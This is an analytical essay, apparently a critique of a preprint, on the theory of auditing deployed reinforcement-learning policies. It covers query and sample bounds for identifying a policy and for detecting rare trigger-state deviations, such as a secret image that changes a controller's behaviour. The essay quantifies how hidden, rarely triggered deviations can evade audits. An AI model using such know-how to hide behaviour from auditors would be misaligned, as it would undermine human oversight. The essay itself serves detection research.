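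Researchers had already covered policies' occupancy measures with a few representatives, but for a purpose other than auditing. *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the choice of representatives as a set-cover problem, aiming to make later learning more efficient. It covers the behaviour of all policies in a class, regardless of the reward they earn. *Statistical Analysis of Policy Space Compression Problem* (2024) compares estimated and true state-action distributions using Rényi divergence, a relative of Kullback-Leibler divergence.

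### The Rashomon effect in classifiers and policies

The capacity takes its name from the film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same incident. Breiman (2001) used the term "Rashomon Effect" for cases where many different models have about the same error. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a linear regression, and many of the resulting equations may fit within 1 per cent of the best while implying that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

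Later work distinguishes the number of good models from the extent to which they disagree about individual cases, a distinction that *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) makes explicit. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, measure the disagreement. For a given input, such as one loan applicant, each near-optimal classifier i produces a distribution pᵢ over c possible classes. Their capacity for that input is

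2^C, where C = max over w of min over q of Σ wᵢ × KL(pᵢ, q)

The distribution q is the centre of the predictions, and the weights wᵢ, which sum to 1, maximize the average divergence from q. With logarithms to base 2, C is the channel capacity of information theory, and 2^C ranges from 1, when all models agree, to c, when for every class some model predicts it with certainty.

Adding more models does not always increase this capacity. In one of Hsu and Calmon's examples, three models give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, while two other models give it 0.85 and 0.10. The capacity is about 1.01 for the three models and 1.37 for the two. Hsu and Calmon prove that no more than c models are needed to reproduce the capacity for any one input.

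Their measure would not be enough for the identity question, because for a policy with two actions it could never exceed 2 in any state, however many candidates the auditor had. The occupancy version has no such limit, because it counts distinct patterns of behaviour across the whole environment.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, reverse the definition by requiring policies to behave identically but differ internally, for example in which inputs most affect their choices. All policies in such a set have the same occupancy measure, so they would add only one ball to the cover and nothing to the capacity.

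Gross and colleagues tested whether such policies exist with a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, each from a different random seed. To compare the networks' behaviour exactly, they used a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach and with what probability. The networks fell into ten groups, with identical behaviour within each group. The largest group contained 82 networks, all certain to complete the five jobs, while the other 18 networks failed at least some of the time. The 82 networks differed in how much they relied on each input. Some relied more on the fuel level than on the taxi's horizontal position, and others relied on it less.

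Gross and colleagues then gave five of these identically behaving policies more jobs than they had trained for. The table shows the probability of completing all the jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |

None of the policies could complete nine jobs. No number of queries in an audit of the five-job task could have distinguished them by their occupancy measures, because the distance between any two of those measures was zero. The policies differed in states that the taxi reached only after its fifth job.

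A majority vote among the five policies completed seven jobs with certainty but never eight. The model checker found that ten jobs were possible if the taxi could take any action that at least one of the five would choose. This is a best case because it assumes the right action is picked each time. The experiment did not test whether an auditor could have used the differences in input rankings to predict which policies would fail first.

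## Identifying the deployed policy from exact action probabilities

The capacity of an audited class is the number of bits needed to name an acceptable occupancy measure. Finding out which one to name can take many more queries than that. With 1,024 candidates, ten queries are enough if each one halves the list, but the auditor needs about a thousand if each can rule out only one candidate. Shihab and colleagues' main theorem covers classes in which each query can rule out only a few candidates.

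The theorem applies even to an auditor who knows all the rewards and transition probabilities and has a list of M candidate policies, one of which the supplier has deployed. The auditor makes exact policy queries, which return full action probabilities. Values in this section lie between 0 and 1.

The preprint includes the checklist that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, requires with submissions. As of October 2026, it appears to have no peer-reviewed version or published reply. The main proof is short enough to check by hand.

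### Sparse signatures

Suppose the candidates share a usual set of action probabilities at each state, which the preprint calls the background response. The candidates have b-sparse signatures if, at every state, at most b of them have different action probabilities from the background response.

The theorem also requires that every candidate is near-optimal and that the occupancy measures of any two candidates are more than 2/H apart in total variation distance. If the deployed policy is equally likely to be any of the M candidates, then after n exact queries

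Pr(the auditor names an occupancy measure within 1/H of the true one) ≤ (nb + 1)/M

To prove this, consider an auditor with a fixed rule, and suppose it receives the background response to every query. It then queries a fixed list of n states and gives a fixed final answer. At each of these states, at most b candidates respond differently, so at most nb candidates could produce any other sequence of responses. Assume the auditor identifies all of these correctly. Every remaining candidate gives the background response at all n states and so leads to the same final answer. That answer can be within 1/H of only one of them, because two occupancy measures within 1/H of the same point are at most 2/H apart. The auditor therefore succeeds for at most nb + 1 of the M candidates.

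By Yao's principle, the same limit applies to auditors who make random choices. To succeed with probability 2/3, an auditor needs at least (2M/3 − 1)/b queries, which is of order M/b. With M = 1,024, this is 682 queries if b = 1 and 86 if b = 8.

The proof does not depend on the candidates being near-optimal, so the bound also holds for 1,024 poor policies. The assumption matters only for interpretation, because it means the auditor cannot shorten the list by checking returns.

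In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) proved an older form of the b = 1 bound for a learner who must identify an unknown set by asking whether particular elements belong to it. Suppose there are N possible sets, and any two of them share the same core of elements and nothing else. An adversary can answer "yes" for elements of the core and "no" for everything else. Each "no" rules out at most one set, so the learner needs N − 1 queries in the worst case. For a policy with two actions, the unknown set is the set of states where the policy departs from the routine. Shihab and colleagues extend the argument to auditors who may make small errors in the occupancy measure and need to succeed only with a stated probability.

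### An environment with 1,024 branches

Shihab and colleagues construct an environment that attains the bound. A robot starts at a junction and moves into one of M branches with equal probability, whatever action it takes. The effective horizon is H = 16M, and each branch has H states. For M = 1,024, H is 16,384 and there are about 16.8 million states. Every action in every state earns a reward of 1.

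The robot can take either a usual action or a distinguished one, and both lead to the same next state. Candidate i takes the distinguished action on branch i and the usual action everywhere else. Only one candidate takes the distinguished action at any given state, so b = 1.

Since every reward is 1, every policy is optimal and the value question takes no queries.

The separation of the occupancy measures is easy to verify. With γ = 1 − 1/16,384, the robot's first 16,384 steps in a branch have a combined discount weight of about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. Since all branches are equally likely, each accounts for at least this share of the robot's discounted time:

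m = 0.63/1,024 ≈ 0.00062

Now compare candidates 3 and 7. On branch 3, candidate 3 has a share m on the distinguished action and none on the usual action, while candidate 7 has the reverse. The absolute differences on this branch add up to 2m. Branch 7 contributes another 2m, and the other branches contribute nothing. Total variation distance is half the sum:

TV(d₃, d₇) = ½ × 4m = 2m ≈ 0.0012

The theorem requires a distance greater than 2/H, about 0.00012, and the actual distance is ten times that. The two candidates spend the same share of time in every state and differ only in the actions they take, so an auditor who recorded only where the robot went could never distinguish them.

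The best the auditor can do is query one state on each of n branches. If it finds the distinguished action, it names the corresponding candidate, and otherwise it guesses among the M − n candidates that remain. Its probability of success is

n/M + (M − n)/M × 1/(M − n) = (n + 1)/M

This equals the upper bound. With M = 1,024, the auditor needs 921 queries to succeed with 90 per cent probability and 1,023 to be certain. An auditor who searches the branches in random order and stops when they find the distinguished action makes about 512 queries on average.

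The preprint also describes a version that looks more like a standard test environment, called the trigger-room benchmark. A corridor leads to one of M side rooms, chosen at random. Each room contains a loop of states with identical rewards, and each candidate acts unusually in one room. The signatures are again 1-sparse, so the query counts are the same. For example, with 128 rooms, 90 per cent success takes 115 queries.

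The bound depends on queries being local, meaning each one reveals the policy's behaviour at a single state. Angluin also considers equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a complete answer and receives a counterexample if it is wrong. If the auditor could propose the routine as the deployed policy, the counterexample would be a state on the deviating branch, and one query would identify the candidate. However, the query would need a truthful answer from someone who already knew the whole policy, such as the developer.

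### A grid with many routes and few queries

Having many candidates does not by itself make identification difficult. Shihab and colleagues show this with the shortest routes across a grid. An eight-by-eight grid has 3,432 such routes, each with 14 moves and the same return.

The auditor can identify the deployed route by querying the policy at the starting corner, moving one square in the direction the policy chooses, and repeating these steps until it reaches the goal. This takes 14 queries. The last one is unnecessary, because by then only one direction leads to the goal.

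The table compares grids to hidden-branch environments with the same number of candidates. The hidden-branch figures are for 90 per cent success, while the auditor in the grid always succeeds.

| Grid | Candidates | Queries in the grid | Queries with hidden branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 70 | 8 | 62 |
| 6 × 6 | 252 | 10 | 226 |
| 7 × 7 | 924 | 12 | 831 |
| 8 × 8 | 3,432 | 14 | 3,088 |

The grid does not have sparse signatures, because half the routes go right at the starting corner and half go down. Whichever response counts as the background, 1,716 candidates give the other one, so b is at least 1,716. The theorem then implies only that 90 per cent success takes at least two queries. This bound is correct but weak, since an auditor who must always name the exact route needs at least 12 right-or-down answers to distinguish 3,432 possibilities.

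*Bandits, Query Learning, and the Haystack Dimension* (Amin, Kearns and Syed, 2010) defines a more general measure of how much queries can reveal. A learner queries an unknown function from a known finite class to find an input where it is highest. Each query eliminates the functions that are inconsistent with the answer. It also eliminates those that are highest at the queried input, because the learner would have succeeded if the unknown function were one of them. Each subset of the class has a largest share that a single query is guaranteed to eliminate, whatever the answer. The haystack dimension is the inverse of the smallest of these shares.

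Any method, even a randomized one, needs an expected number of queries of at least one sixth of the haystack dimension on its worst function. A greedy method, which always makes the query guaranteed to eliminate the most functions, needs at most the haystack dimension times the natural logarithm of the number of functions. We can apply these bounds to the hidden branches by treating each candidate as a function that is 1 on its own branch and 0 elsewhere. Finding the maximum is then the same as finding the branch, and the haystack dimension is 1,024.

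Amin and colleagues also show how a little extra information can remove the difficulty. In one of their examples, each of 2ⁿ functions has its maximum at a different hidden point, but its values at n other points encode that location in binary. The hidden-branch environment could be changed in the same way. The robot would first pass through ten states where its action affects neither the reward nor the next state, and each candidate's actions there would encode its number in binary. Ten queries would then identify any of the 1,024 candidates, although each would still depart from the routine on a single branch. The signatures would no longer be sparse, because at each of the ten states half the candidates would take one action and half the other.

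Exact action probabilities may often identify a trained neural network even if nobody designed them to, because networks trained from different random seeds usually give slightly different probabilities at nearly every state. An auditor with an exact copy of every candidate might be able to identify the deployed one with a single exact query. Sparse signatures are more plausible when the candidates are copies of one program, each with an exception added for a particular input.

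### Watching runs instead of choosing states

An auditor who can only watch runs can identify a grid route from a single run, but finding a hidden branch takes many more. Each run enters the deviating branch with probability 1/1,024, so after n runs the auditor has seen the deviation with probability

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)ⁿ

The auditor needs about 2,350 runs to succeed with probability 0.9, counting the chance that it guesses correctly among the branches it has not seen. This is about two and a half times the 921 exact queries, because many runs enter branches that the auditor has already seen. The auditor can stop each run after the robot's first action in a branch, so the runs can be short even though the horizon is 16,384.

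In general, the number of runs depends much more on how often candidates differ than on how many there are. Suppose all the candidates are deterministic, and the auditor discards every candidate that would have acted differently at any point in a run it has watched. A candidate that differs from the deployed policy in a share η of runs survives n runs with probability (1 − η)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ηn). With M candidates, the chance that any such candidate survives is at most δ after

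n = ln(M/δ)/η

runs. For η = δ = 0.05, this is 199 runs for 1,024 candidates and only 476 for a billion (2³⁰).

The same logarithm appears in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from recorded runs. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) describe a standard result for copying a deterministic expert whose policy belongs to a known class Π. After n runs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average rate of wrong actions over the steps of the expert's runs is at most of order log(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. They note that this rate cannot be improved in general, even for a class of two policies. If two policies differ in only one run in a thousand, the auditor needs about a thousand runs to have a good chance of seeing the difference.

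In the hidden-branch environment, any two candidates differ in only 2 of 1,024 runs. After 199 runs, the auditor has most likely not seen the deviation, and more than 800 candidates remain. Whichever one it names will act differently from the deployed policy in about 0.2 per cent of runs. That would be close enough for many purposes, but not for the identity question as the preprint defines it.

Angluin found a similar gap between exact and approximate identification. When the unknown set contains only one of the 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, finding it exactly can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries. Finding an answer that is probably approximately correct takes a number of random examples that grows linearly with n, because mistaking the unknown string for another causes almost no error if it almost never appears among the examples.

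### What "exponentially hard" means here

The bound grows exponentially with the capacity, log₂ M, but only linearly with the number of candidates. With hidden branches, it also grows linearly with the horizon, H = 16M.

The horizon has to grow with the number of branches because the permitted error is 1/H. Each candidate differs from the routine on one branch, which accounts for at most 1/M of the robot's time. If H were 1,000 instead of 16,384, the permitted error would be 0.001, slightly more than 1/1,024. The auditor could then give the routine's occupancy measure as the answer and be right for every candidate without making any queries.

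A similar trade-off limits the theorem in every environment. Suppose the robot follows the routine throughout, and let τᵢ be the first step at which it reaches a state where candidate i would respond differently. Candidate i and the routine behave identically before that step, and the remaining steps have a combined weight of γ^τᵢ. If d₀ is the occupancy measure of the routine, then

TV(dᵢ, d₀) ≤ E[γ^τᵢ]

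At most b candidates respond differently at any one state, so at most b of them can have the same value of τᵢ in a given run. Adding up over all the candidates gives

Σᵢ TV(dᵢ, d₀) ≤ b × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = bH

Because the candidates are more than 2/H apart, at most one of them can be within 1/H of the routine. Each of the other M − 1 contributes more than 1/H to the sum. Hence

(M − 1)/H < bH, and so M < bH² + 1

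When the permitted error is 1/H, the theorem's lower bound of order M/b queries therefore cannot exceed order H², so no environment can make it exponential in the horizon. With b = 1 and H = 10, there can be at most 100 candidates. The bound can reach order H² if a single unusual action can send the robot into a loop of its own for the rest of the run.

An auditor that knows the environment can also work without sparse signatures, by simulating runs of the deployed policy. At each step, it makes one exact query to get the action probabilities and draws the next state itself, then ends the run with probability 1 − γ. It discards every candidate whose probabilities differ from any answer it has received.

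Because a run reaches step t with probability γᵗ, the inequality for TV(dᵢ, d₀), applied to the deployed policy instead of the routine, shows that each run exposes any candidate at least 1/H away with probability at least 1/H. By the same calculation as for watched runs, H ln(M/δ) simulated runs are enough to discard all such candidates, with probability at least 1 − δ. A run has H steps on average, so the expected number of queries is

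H² ln(M/δ)

For H = 100, δ = 0.05 and 2⁴⁰ candidates, this method takes about 307,000 queries. The query count does not depend on the number of states and grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. But in the hidden-branch environment, the method would need far more queries than querying one state per branch, because H is so large.

Certifying that a policy is near-optimal can be much harder than identifying the policy. In the tree with 40 two-way decisions, certification took about 990 billion tries, because a single better leaf might be anywhere. Identifying which of the 2⁴⁰ routes a deterministic policy takes through the same tree needs only 40 exact queries, one at each decision.

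Querying every state also always works, even without a list of candidates, because it reveals the whole policy. This takes three queries in the warehouse and about 16.8 million with 1,024 hidden branches, which is feasible if the policy is a file on a computer.

### When the search is prohibitive

Querying every state is impossible when the states are images or long histories. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰. A controller that acts on its last 40 yes-or-no signals has about 1.1 trillion possible states.

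Suppose the supplier's controller follows a known routine except on one secret ten-by-ten black-and-white image. Each possible image is a candidate, and each query can rule out one candidate. To find the secret image with 90 per cent probability, the auditor would have to query 90 per cent of all possible images, which would take about 36 trillion years at a billion queries a second. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

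The auditor would usually not need this search to answer the preprint's identity question. If the images appear equally often, the secret one changes the robot's behaviour in only about one step in 10³⁰. The candidates' occupancy measures are then almost identical, so for any realistic horizon H, the auditor could report the routine's occupancy measure and be within 1/H of the correct one. But the secret image may still matter to the owner, because someone who knows it could hold it up to the camera.

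An auditor who is worried about such triggers needs a much smaller permitted error. If it is η instead of 1/H, and the candidates are more than 2η apart, the argument that limited M to about bH² gives

M < bH/η + 1

With b = 1 and H = 100, the theorem can require a trillion queries only if η is below about one in ten billion. The number of queries becomes prohibitive when the auditor cares about deviations that almost never occur in normal operation.

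An auditor who has the network's weights can analyse the network instead of querying it, but the analysis can take a prohibitive amount of computing time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) discusses methods for computing the complete set of inputs on which a policy network takes an unsafe action. Computing this set exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the number of inputs and the depth of the network.

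### Whether the difficulty is in finding a cover

An audited class may contain infinitely many policies, for example if some choose actions at random. The auditor then cannot list them all but may be able to use a finite cover. Shihab and colleagues give conditions under which a finite cover is enough.

The preprint assumes that the auditor has K representatives such that every near-optimal occupancy measure in the class is within 1/(2H) of at least one of them. The auditor also needs a set Q of query states that separates the representatives, meaning any two of them give different action probabilities at some state in Q. Finally, every near-optimal policy in the class must have a nearby representative that gives exactly the same action probabilities at every state in Q, a condition the preprint calls transcript compatibility.

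Under these conditions, the auditor queries every state in Q and looks for a representative that would have given the same answers. Transcript compatibility guarantees that at least one such representative is within 1/(2H) of the deployed policy. No two representatives give the same answers on all of Q, so this is the only match. After |Q| queries, the auditor outputs this representative's occupancy measure.

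Transcript compatibility requires the answers to match exactly. Suppose a representative always goes right at a certain state, and the deployed policy goes right there 99 per cent of the time. Their occupancy measures may be only 0.01 apart, but their answers differ, so the auditor would find no match. A larger cover would not help if policies in the class can go right at that state with any probability, because a finite list cannot contain them all.

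The set Q is also fixed in advance, which can increase the number of queries. The eight-by-eight grid has 49 squares where both moves are possible. An auditor who follows the route queries only the squares on that route, while an auditor with a fixed list must also include squares the route may avoid.

Shihab and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the difficulty isolated by their exact-query theorem lies in discovering the cover rather than in identifying the policy afterwards. The auditor in that theorem already knows all M candidates, which form a cover in the hidden-branch environment. It therefore has no cover to discover, but it still needs 921 queries for 90 per cent success.

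The cover theorem leads to the same conclusion. In the hidden-branch environment, the preprint's choice of Q contains one state from each branch, so identifying the policy takes K = 1,024 queries even when the cover is given. Leaving out one branch would save only one query. All of the queries are used in the identification step, which the remark describes as easy.

Computing a cover may take time exponential in the capacity, as Shihab and colleagues note, but an auditor who knows the environment and the class can do it without querying the policy. The preprint separately proves that a data structure able to represent any subset of K targets needs at least K bits of storage, because there are 2^K subsets. The 921 queries are necessary because each answer rules out only one of the candidates already on the auditor's list, not because of computing time or storage.

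## Finding a rare deviation from sampled actions

An auditor with exact queries recognises a deviation as soon as it queries a state where the policy deviates. A sampled query returns a single action, which may look normal even at such a state, so the auditor has to decide how long to keep sampling a state before moving on.

Shihab and colleagues model this problem as a test with M trigger states. At a normal trigger state, each query produces an action drawn from a distribution p₀. Either all M states are normal, or one of them, chosen uniformly at random, produces actions drawn from a different distribution p₁. The auditor knows both distributions and can choose each query based on earlier answers. It must decide whether there is an altered state, but need not identify it. The test does not use returns, so the scale of values does not matter.

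The auditor's total error is the probability of a false alarm when every state is normal plus the probability of missing an altered state. The signal β is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between normal and altered behaviour:

β = KL(p₀, p₁)

Suppose a normal robot never takes a certain dangerous action, and an altered one takes it 1 per cent of the time at its trigger state. Here β = −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. The auditor needs 110 samples from a state to have a two-thirds chance of seeing the action if that state is the trigger. For a total error of 1/3, it therefore needs 110 samples from each of the M states, or 110M in total.

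### Why the test takes order M/β samples

Let P₀ be the distribution of everything the auditor observes in n queries when all states are normal, and Pᵢ the distribution when state i is altered. Let P_mix be the average of the M distributions Pᵢ.

The proof starts with the chain rule for divergence. The auditor's rule for choosing the next state is the same under P₀ and Pᵢ and cancels out of their ratio. As in the proof for a hidden better action, this leaves only the samples from state i, each of which contributes β on average. If Nᵢ is the number of times the auditor samples state i, then

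KL(P₀, Pᵢ) = E₀[Nᵢ] × β

The next step uses convexity, which means that the divergence from P₀ to an average of distributions is at most the average of the divergences. Since the Nᵢ add up to at most n,

KL(P₀, P_mix) ≤ (β/M) × Σᵢ E₀[Nᵢ] ≤ nβ/M

Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance:

TV(P₀, P_mix) ≤ √(nβ/(2M))

The total error of any test is at least 1 − TV(P₀, P_mix). For a total error of at most 1/3, the distance must be at least 2/3, so nβ/(2M) must be at least 4/9. Hence

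n ≥ 8M/(9β)

Shihab and colleagues state this result only as an order of magnitude. With the explicit constant, the example of the dangerous action needs at least 88 samples per state, and 110 are enough. The proof for a hidden better action gives the same constant when each error probability is 1/6. That proof requires the auditor to be reliable wherever the better action is, whereas the mixture argument covers auditors who are reliable only on average over the M positions.

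Pinsker's inequality gives a weak bound when the permitted error is small, because the requirement it produces never exceeds 2M/β. Castro (2012), in *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation*, had already proved a bound of the same M/β form for signals in normally distributed noise, using a different inequality, 1 − TV ≥ ½e^(−KL). For a total error of e, this gives

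n ≥ (M/β) × ln(1/(2e))

At a total error of 1 per cent, the requirement is 3.9M/β, about twice what Pinsker's inequality gives.

### A shift from 0.50 to 0.52

Suppose there are 64 trigger states and two actions. A normal state returns each action with probability 0.50, and the altered state returns one of them with probability 0.52. Then

β = 0.5 ln(0.50/0.52) + 0.5 ln(0.50/0.48) ≈ 0.00080

8M/(9β) ≈ 71,000 samples

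With exact queries, 64 would be enough to settle the matter with certainty.

Shihab and colleagues give a figure of 160,000 samples for this case. They write the shift of 0.02 as ρΔ, with ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, and compute M/(ρ²Δ²). Their theorem assumes only that β is at most some constant times ρ²Δ². That constant is about 2 here, but their table omits it, so 160,000 is an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a proven minimum. An adaptive test described below needs fewer than 100,000 samples on average.

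The preprint also restates the bound as exponential in the capacity, provided the M altered policies are near-optimal and their occupancy measures are more than 2/H apart. A small shift makes this condition harder to meet. In the hidden-branch environment with H = 16M, suppose each candidate tosses a fair coin everywhere except on its own branch, where it takes the distinguished action with probability 0.52. Any two candidates' occupancy measures are then about 0.025/M apart, but the condition requires more than 0.125/M, so the horizon would have to be about five times longer to meet it. At H = 16M, the auditor could answer the identity question without any queries by naming the occupancy measure of a policy that tosses a fair coin everywhere. Detecting whether any branch has the shift would still take at least 71,000 samples for M = 64.

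### When the signal is strong

The number of queries given by M/β falls towards zero as the signal grows. But even if one sample is enough to recognise the altered state, the auditor still has to query that state.

The preprint illustrates the problem with a visual-control example, Breakout from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games that Young and Tian (2019) introduced in *MinAtar* for reinforcement-learning research. The player receives a ten-by-ten grid with several yes-or-no layers for objects such as the ball and the bricks. According to *β-DQN* (2025), the six available actions are four moves, firing and doing nothing.

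Shihab and colleagues trained five policies with DQN, a standard method that learns the value of each action, for five million frames each. The deployed policies take a random action about 10 per cent of the time. At a normal screen, the preferred action therefore has a probability of 0.917 and each of the others 0.017. The imposed deviation swaps the probabilities of the preferred action and one specified worse action at a single screen, which gives

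β = 0.9 × ln(0.917/0.017) ≈ 3.61

For 100 candidate screens, M/β is 28. An auditor that makes 28 queries leaves at least 72 screens unchecked, so it cannot achieve a total error of 1/3.

To prove this for every auditor, imagine running the same auditor twice with the same random numbers, once with all screens normal and once with screen i altered. The two runs are identical until the auditor queries screen i. The distance between P₀ and Pᵢ is therefore at most the probability that the auditor queries screen i when all screens are normal. Averaging over the M screens gives

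TV(P₀, P_mix) ≤ (1/M) × E₀[number of different screens queried] ≤ n/M

The total error is at least 1 − n/M, so a total error of 1/3 takes at least 2M/3 queries. With the bound from Pinsker's inequality, this gives

n ≥ max{8M/(9β), 2M/3}

The second term is larger whenever β exceeds 4/3.

| Candidate screens | M/β, as in the preprint | Required by 2M/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 278 | 667 |
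| 10,000 | 2,773 | 6,667 |

The preprint's theorem remains true for strong signals, because a lower bound can be below the true number of queries and still be correct. But it is a mistake to use M/β to estimate how many queries the audit needs. If the policies took a random action only 1 per cent of the time, β would be 6.3 and M/β would be 16 queries for 100 screens. With no random actions, β would be infinite and M/β would be zero.

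The bound of 67 queries is close to what an auditor can achieve. An auditor can pick 71 of the 100 screens at random and sample them one at a time. It moves on from a screen once the preferred action leads the specified worse action by one, and raises the alarm once the worse action leads by two. This test has a total error just below 1/3 and takes about 79 queries on average when every screen is normal.

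An auditor who watches the game instead of querying the policy gets a weaker signal, because MinAtar repeats the previous action 10 per cent of the time regardless of the policy's choice. If the previous action was the one the policy would normally prefer at the altered screen, β falls from 3.61 to about 1.9.

### What the robot and game figures show

The preprint's continuous-control example uses AntMaze, a task from the *D4RL* (2020) collection. According to *GoldenStart* (2026), a four-legged robot with eight degrees of freedom must reach a goal in a maze and receives a reward only on arrival.

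Shihab and colleagues trained five policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method whose policies add random noise to their actions, for a million steps each. They kept versions with a normalized return of at least 0.8. From 100 runs per policy, they grouped the bottleneck states that the robot visited into candidate trigger points, and they measured the standard deviation σ of the action noise there as about 0.5. They then imposed a deviation by shifting the average action at one trigger point by Δ. For normally distributed noise,

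β = Δ²/(2σ²)

A shift of 0.1 gives β = 0.02, and a shift of 0.5 gives β = 0.5. The table shows the resulting sample counts. The scan figures are 5M ln(M)/β, the number of samples the preprint allows for a test that examines all the candidates.

| Candidate triggers | Shift | M/β | Preprint's scan figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 14,979 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 40 | 600 |
| 80 | 0.1 | 4,000 | 87,641 |
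| 80 | 0.5 | 160 | 3,506 |
| 160 | 0.1 | 8,000 | 203,007 |
| 160 | 0.5 | 320 | 8,121 |

All of these signals are below 4/3, so M/β is a reasonable guide to the minimum number of samples. With the constant 8/9, the first row requires at least 889 samples.

These figures are the numbers of samples the theorem requires if a trained robot has this much action noise and a deviation of this size at one of the listed points. They do not measure how hard it is to audit AntMaze. The only measured quantity is σ. Shihab and colleagues chose the shifts, and their code sets the number of triggers to ten times the number of paths. In the Breakout example, they also chose the numbers of screens, and β follows from the rate of random actions and the number of actions. They describe both examples as mappings from measured quantities to the theorem, not as proof that all such environments are hard.

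The results also depend heavily on the details of the deviation and the noise. If the deviation shifted each of the robot's eight action components by 0.1, β would be 0.16 instead of 0.02, and M/β for 20 triggers would fall from 1,000 to 125. If the supplier turned the noise off, one query at the altered point would reveal the shift, and 14 queries would be enough for a total error of 1/3.

The preprint says that 1,000 simulated trials per setting validated the detector, but it does not report detection rates or false-alarm rates. The trial outputs are in a separate anonymous archive. The preprint does not report the returns of the altered policies, so it does not show that they are still near-optimal. The list of candidates is also limited to points that the robot or the game reached in the recorded runs, so an auditor who tests every candidate learns nothing about a trigger that is not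 on the list.

### Why a fixed scan needs more samples

The preprint's scan figures contain an extra factor of ln M. A fixed scan samples every state the same number of times, m, and raises the alarm if the most suspicious state exceeds a threshold. Even if all M states are normal, the most suspicious one typically lies about √(2 ln M) standard errors above the average, purely by chance. The threshold has to be about this high to avoid false alarms. For a small shift, the altered state lies about √(2βm) standard errors above the average. It reaches the threshold when

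√(2βm) ≈ √(2 ln M), so m ≈ ln(M)/β

The whole scan therefore takes on the order of M ln(M)/β samples.

An adaptive test avoids the extra factor by taking fewer samples from states that look normal. The auditor can test the states one at a time, applying the likelihood-ratio test for a hidden better action with the ratio of p₁ to p₀. With 64 states, the auditor leaves a state when the ratio falls to 0.3 and raises the alarm when it reaches 1,920. The probability of missing the altered state is at most 0.3. In each normal state, the ratio reaches 1,920 with probability at most 1/1,920, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 64/1,920, or 1/30. The total error is at most 1/3.

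The upper threshold grows with M, but normal states almost never get near it. The auditor leaves a typical normal state after about ln(1/0.3)/β samples, or 1.2/β, however many states there are. The number of samples grows with ln M only at the altered state.

The sample counts for the shift from 0.50 to 0.52 among 64 states compare as follows. The fixed scan's count uses the normal approximation.

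| Method or bound | Samples |
|---|---|
| Proven minimum for total error 1/3 | 71,000 |
| Adaptive test, average when all states are normal | under 100,000 |
| Preprint's M/(ρ²Δ²) | 160,000 |
| Fixed scan for total error 1/3 | about 540,000 |
| Preprint's scan figure | 3.3 million |

With 1,024 states, the adaptive test takes about 1.6 million samples and the fixed scan about 12.6 million.

### The search for a biased coin

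In a closely related search problem, a bag contains infinitely many coins, a share π of which are biased towards heads, and the searcher has to find one of these with as few flips as possible. *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (Chandrasekaran and Karp, 2012) gives an adaptive strategy that minimizes the expected number of flips under a particular probabilistic model.

Malloy, Tang and Nowak (2012), in *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations*, prove that any reliable search takes at least on the order of

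(1/π) × max{1, 1/KL(p₀, p₁)}

samples. With π = 1/M, this has the same form as the combined bound above. A series of likelihood-ratio tests comes within a constant factor of it. For coins that land heads with probability 0.51 or 0.49, the procedure is simple enough to do by hand. The searcher adds 1 to a count for each head and subtracts 1 for each tail, discards the coin if the count falls below zero, and accepts it if the count reaches an upper limit.

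Malloy and colleagues also prove that a search with a fixed number of flips per coin needs at least on the order of ln(1/π) times as many flips as the best adaptive search. If one coin in 1,024 favours heads, their formulas give about 1.3 million flips for the adaptive search and at least 5.1 million for any fixed search with an error probability of 1/3. Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016) also conclude in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* that a fixed search needs more flips by a logarithmic factor, even with the best choice of sample size.

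These results do not transfer directly to the audit. A searcher can discard a coin after a single tail because the bag contains many other biased coins. An auditor who discards the only altered state will miss it, so the test above discards a state only when its likelihood ratio falls to 0.3. Castro's bound concerns detection among a fixed number of candidates, but his proof that adaptive methods nearly attain it requires slightly more than one altered entry. The test above works for a single altered state if the auditor knows p₀ and p₁, so adaptive search removes the factor of ln M in the preprint's model.

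Malloy and colleagues propose sequential thresholding for searches where the size of the deviation is unknown. The searcher takes one sample from a population, then two new ones, then three, and moves on to the next population as soon as a batch falls below a threshold. The threshold is set so that batches from a normal population fall below it half the time. SETI uses a similar procedure to look for radio signals from other stars. If only one state were altered, an auditor would have to set lower thresholds so that this state was unlikely to fall below the threshold in any round.

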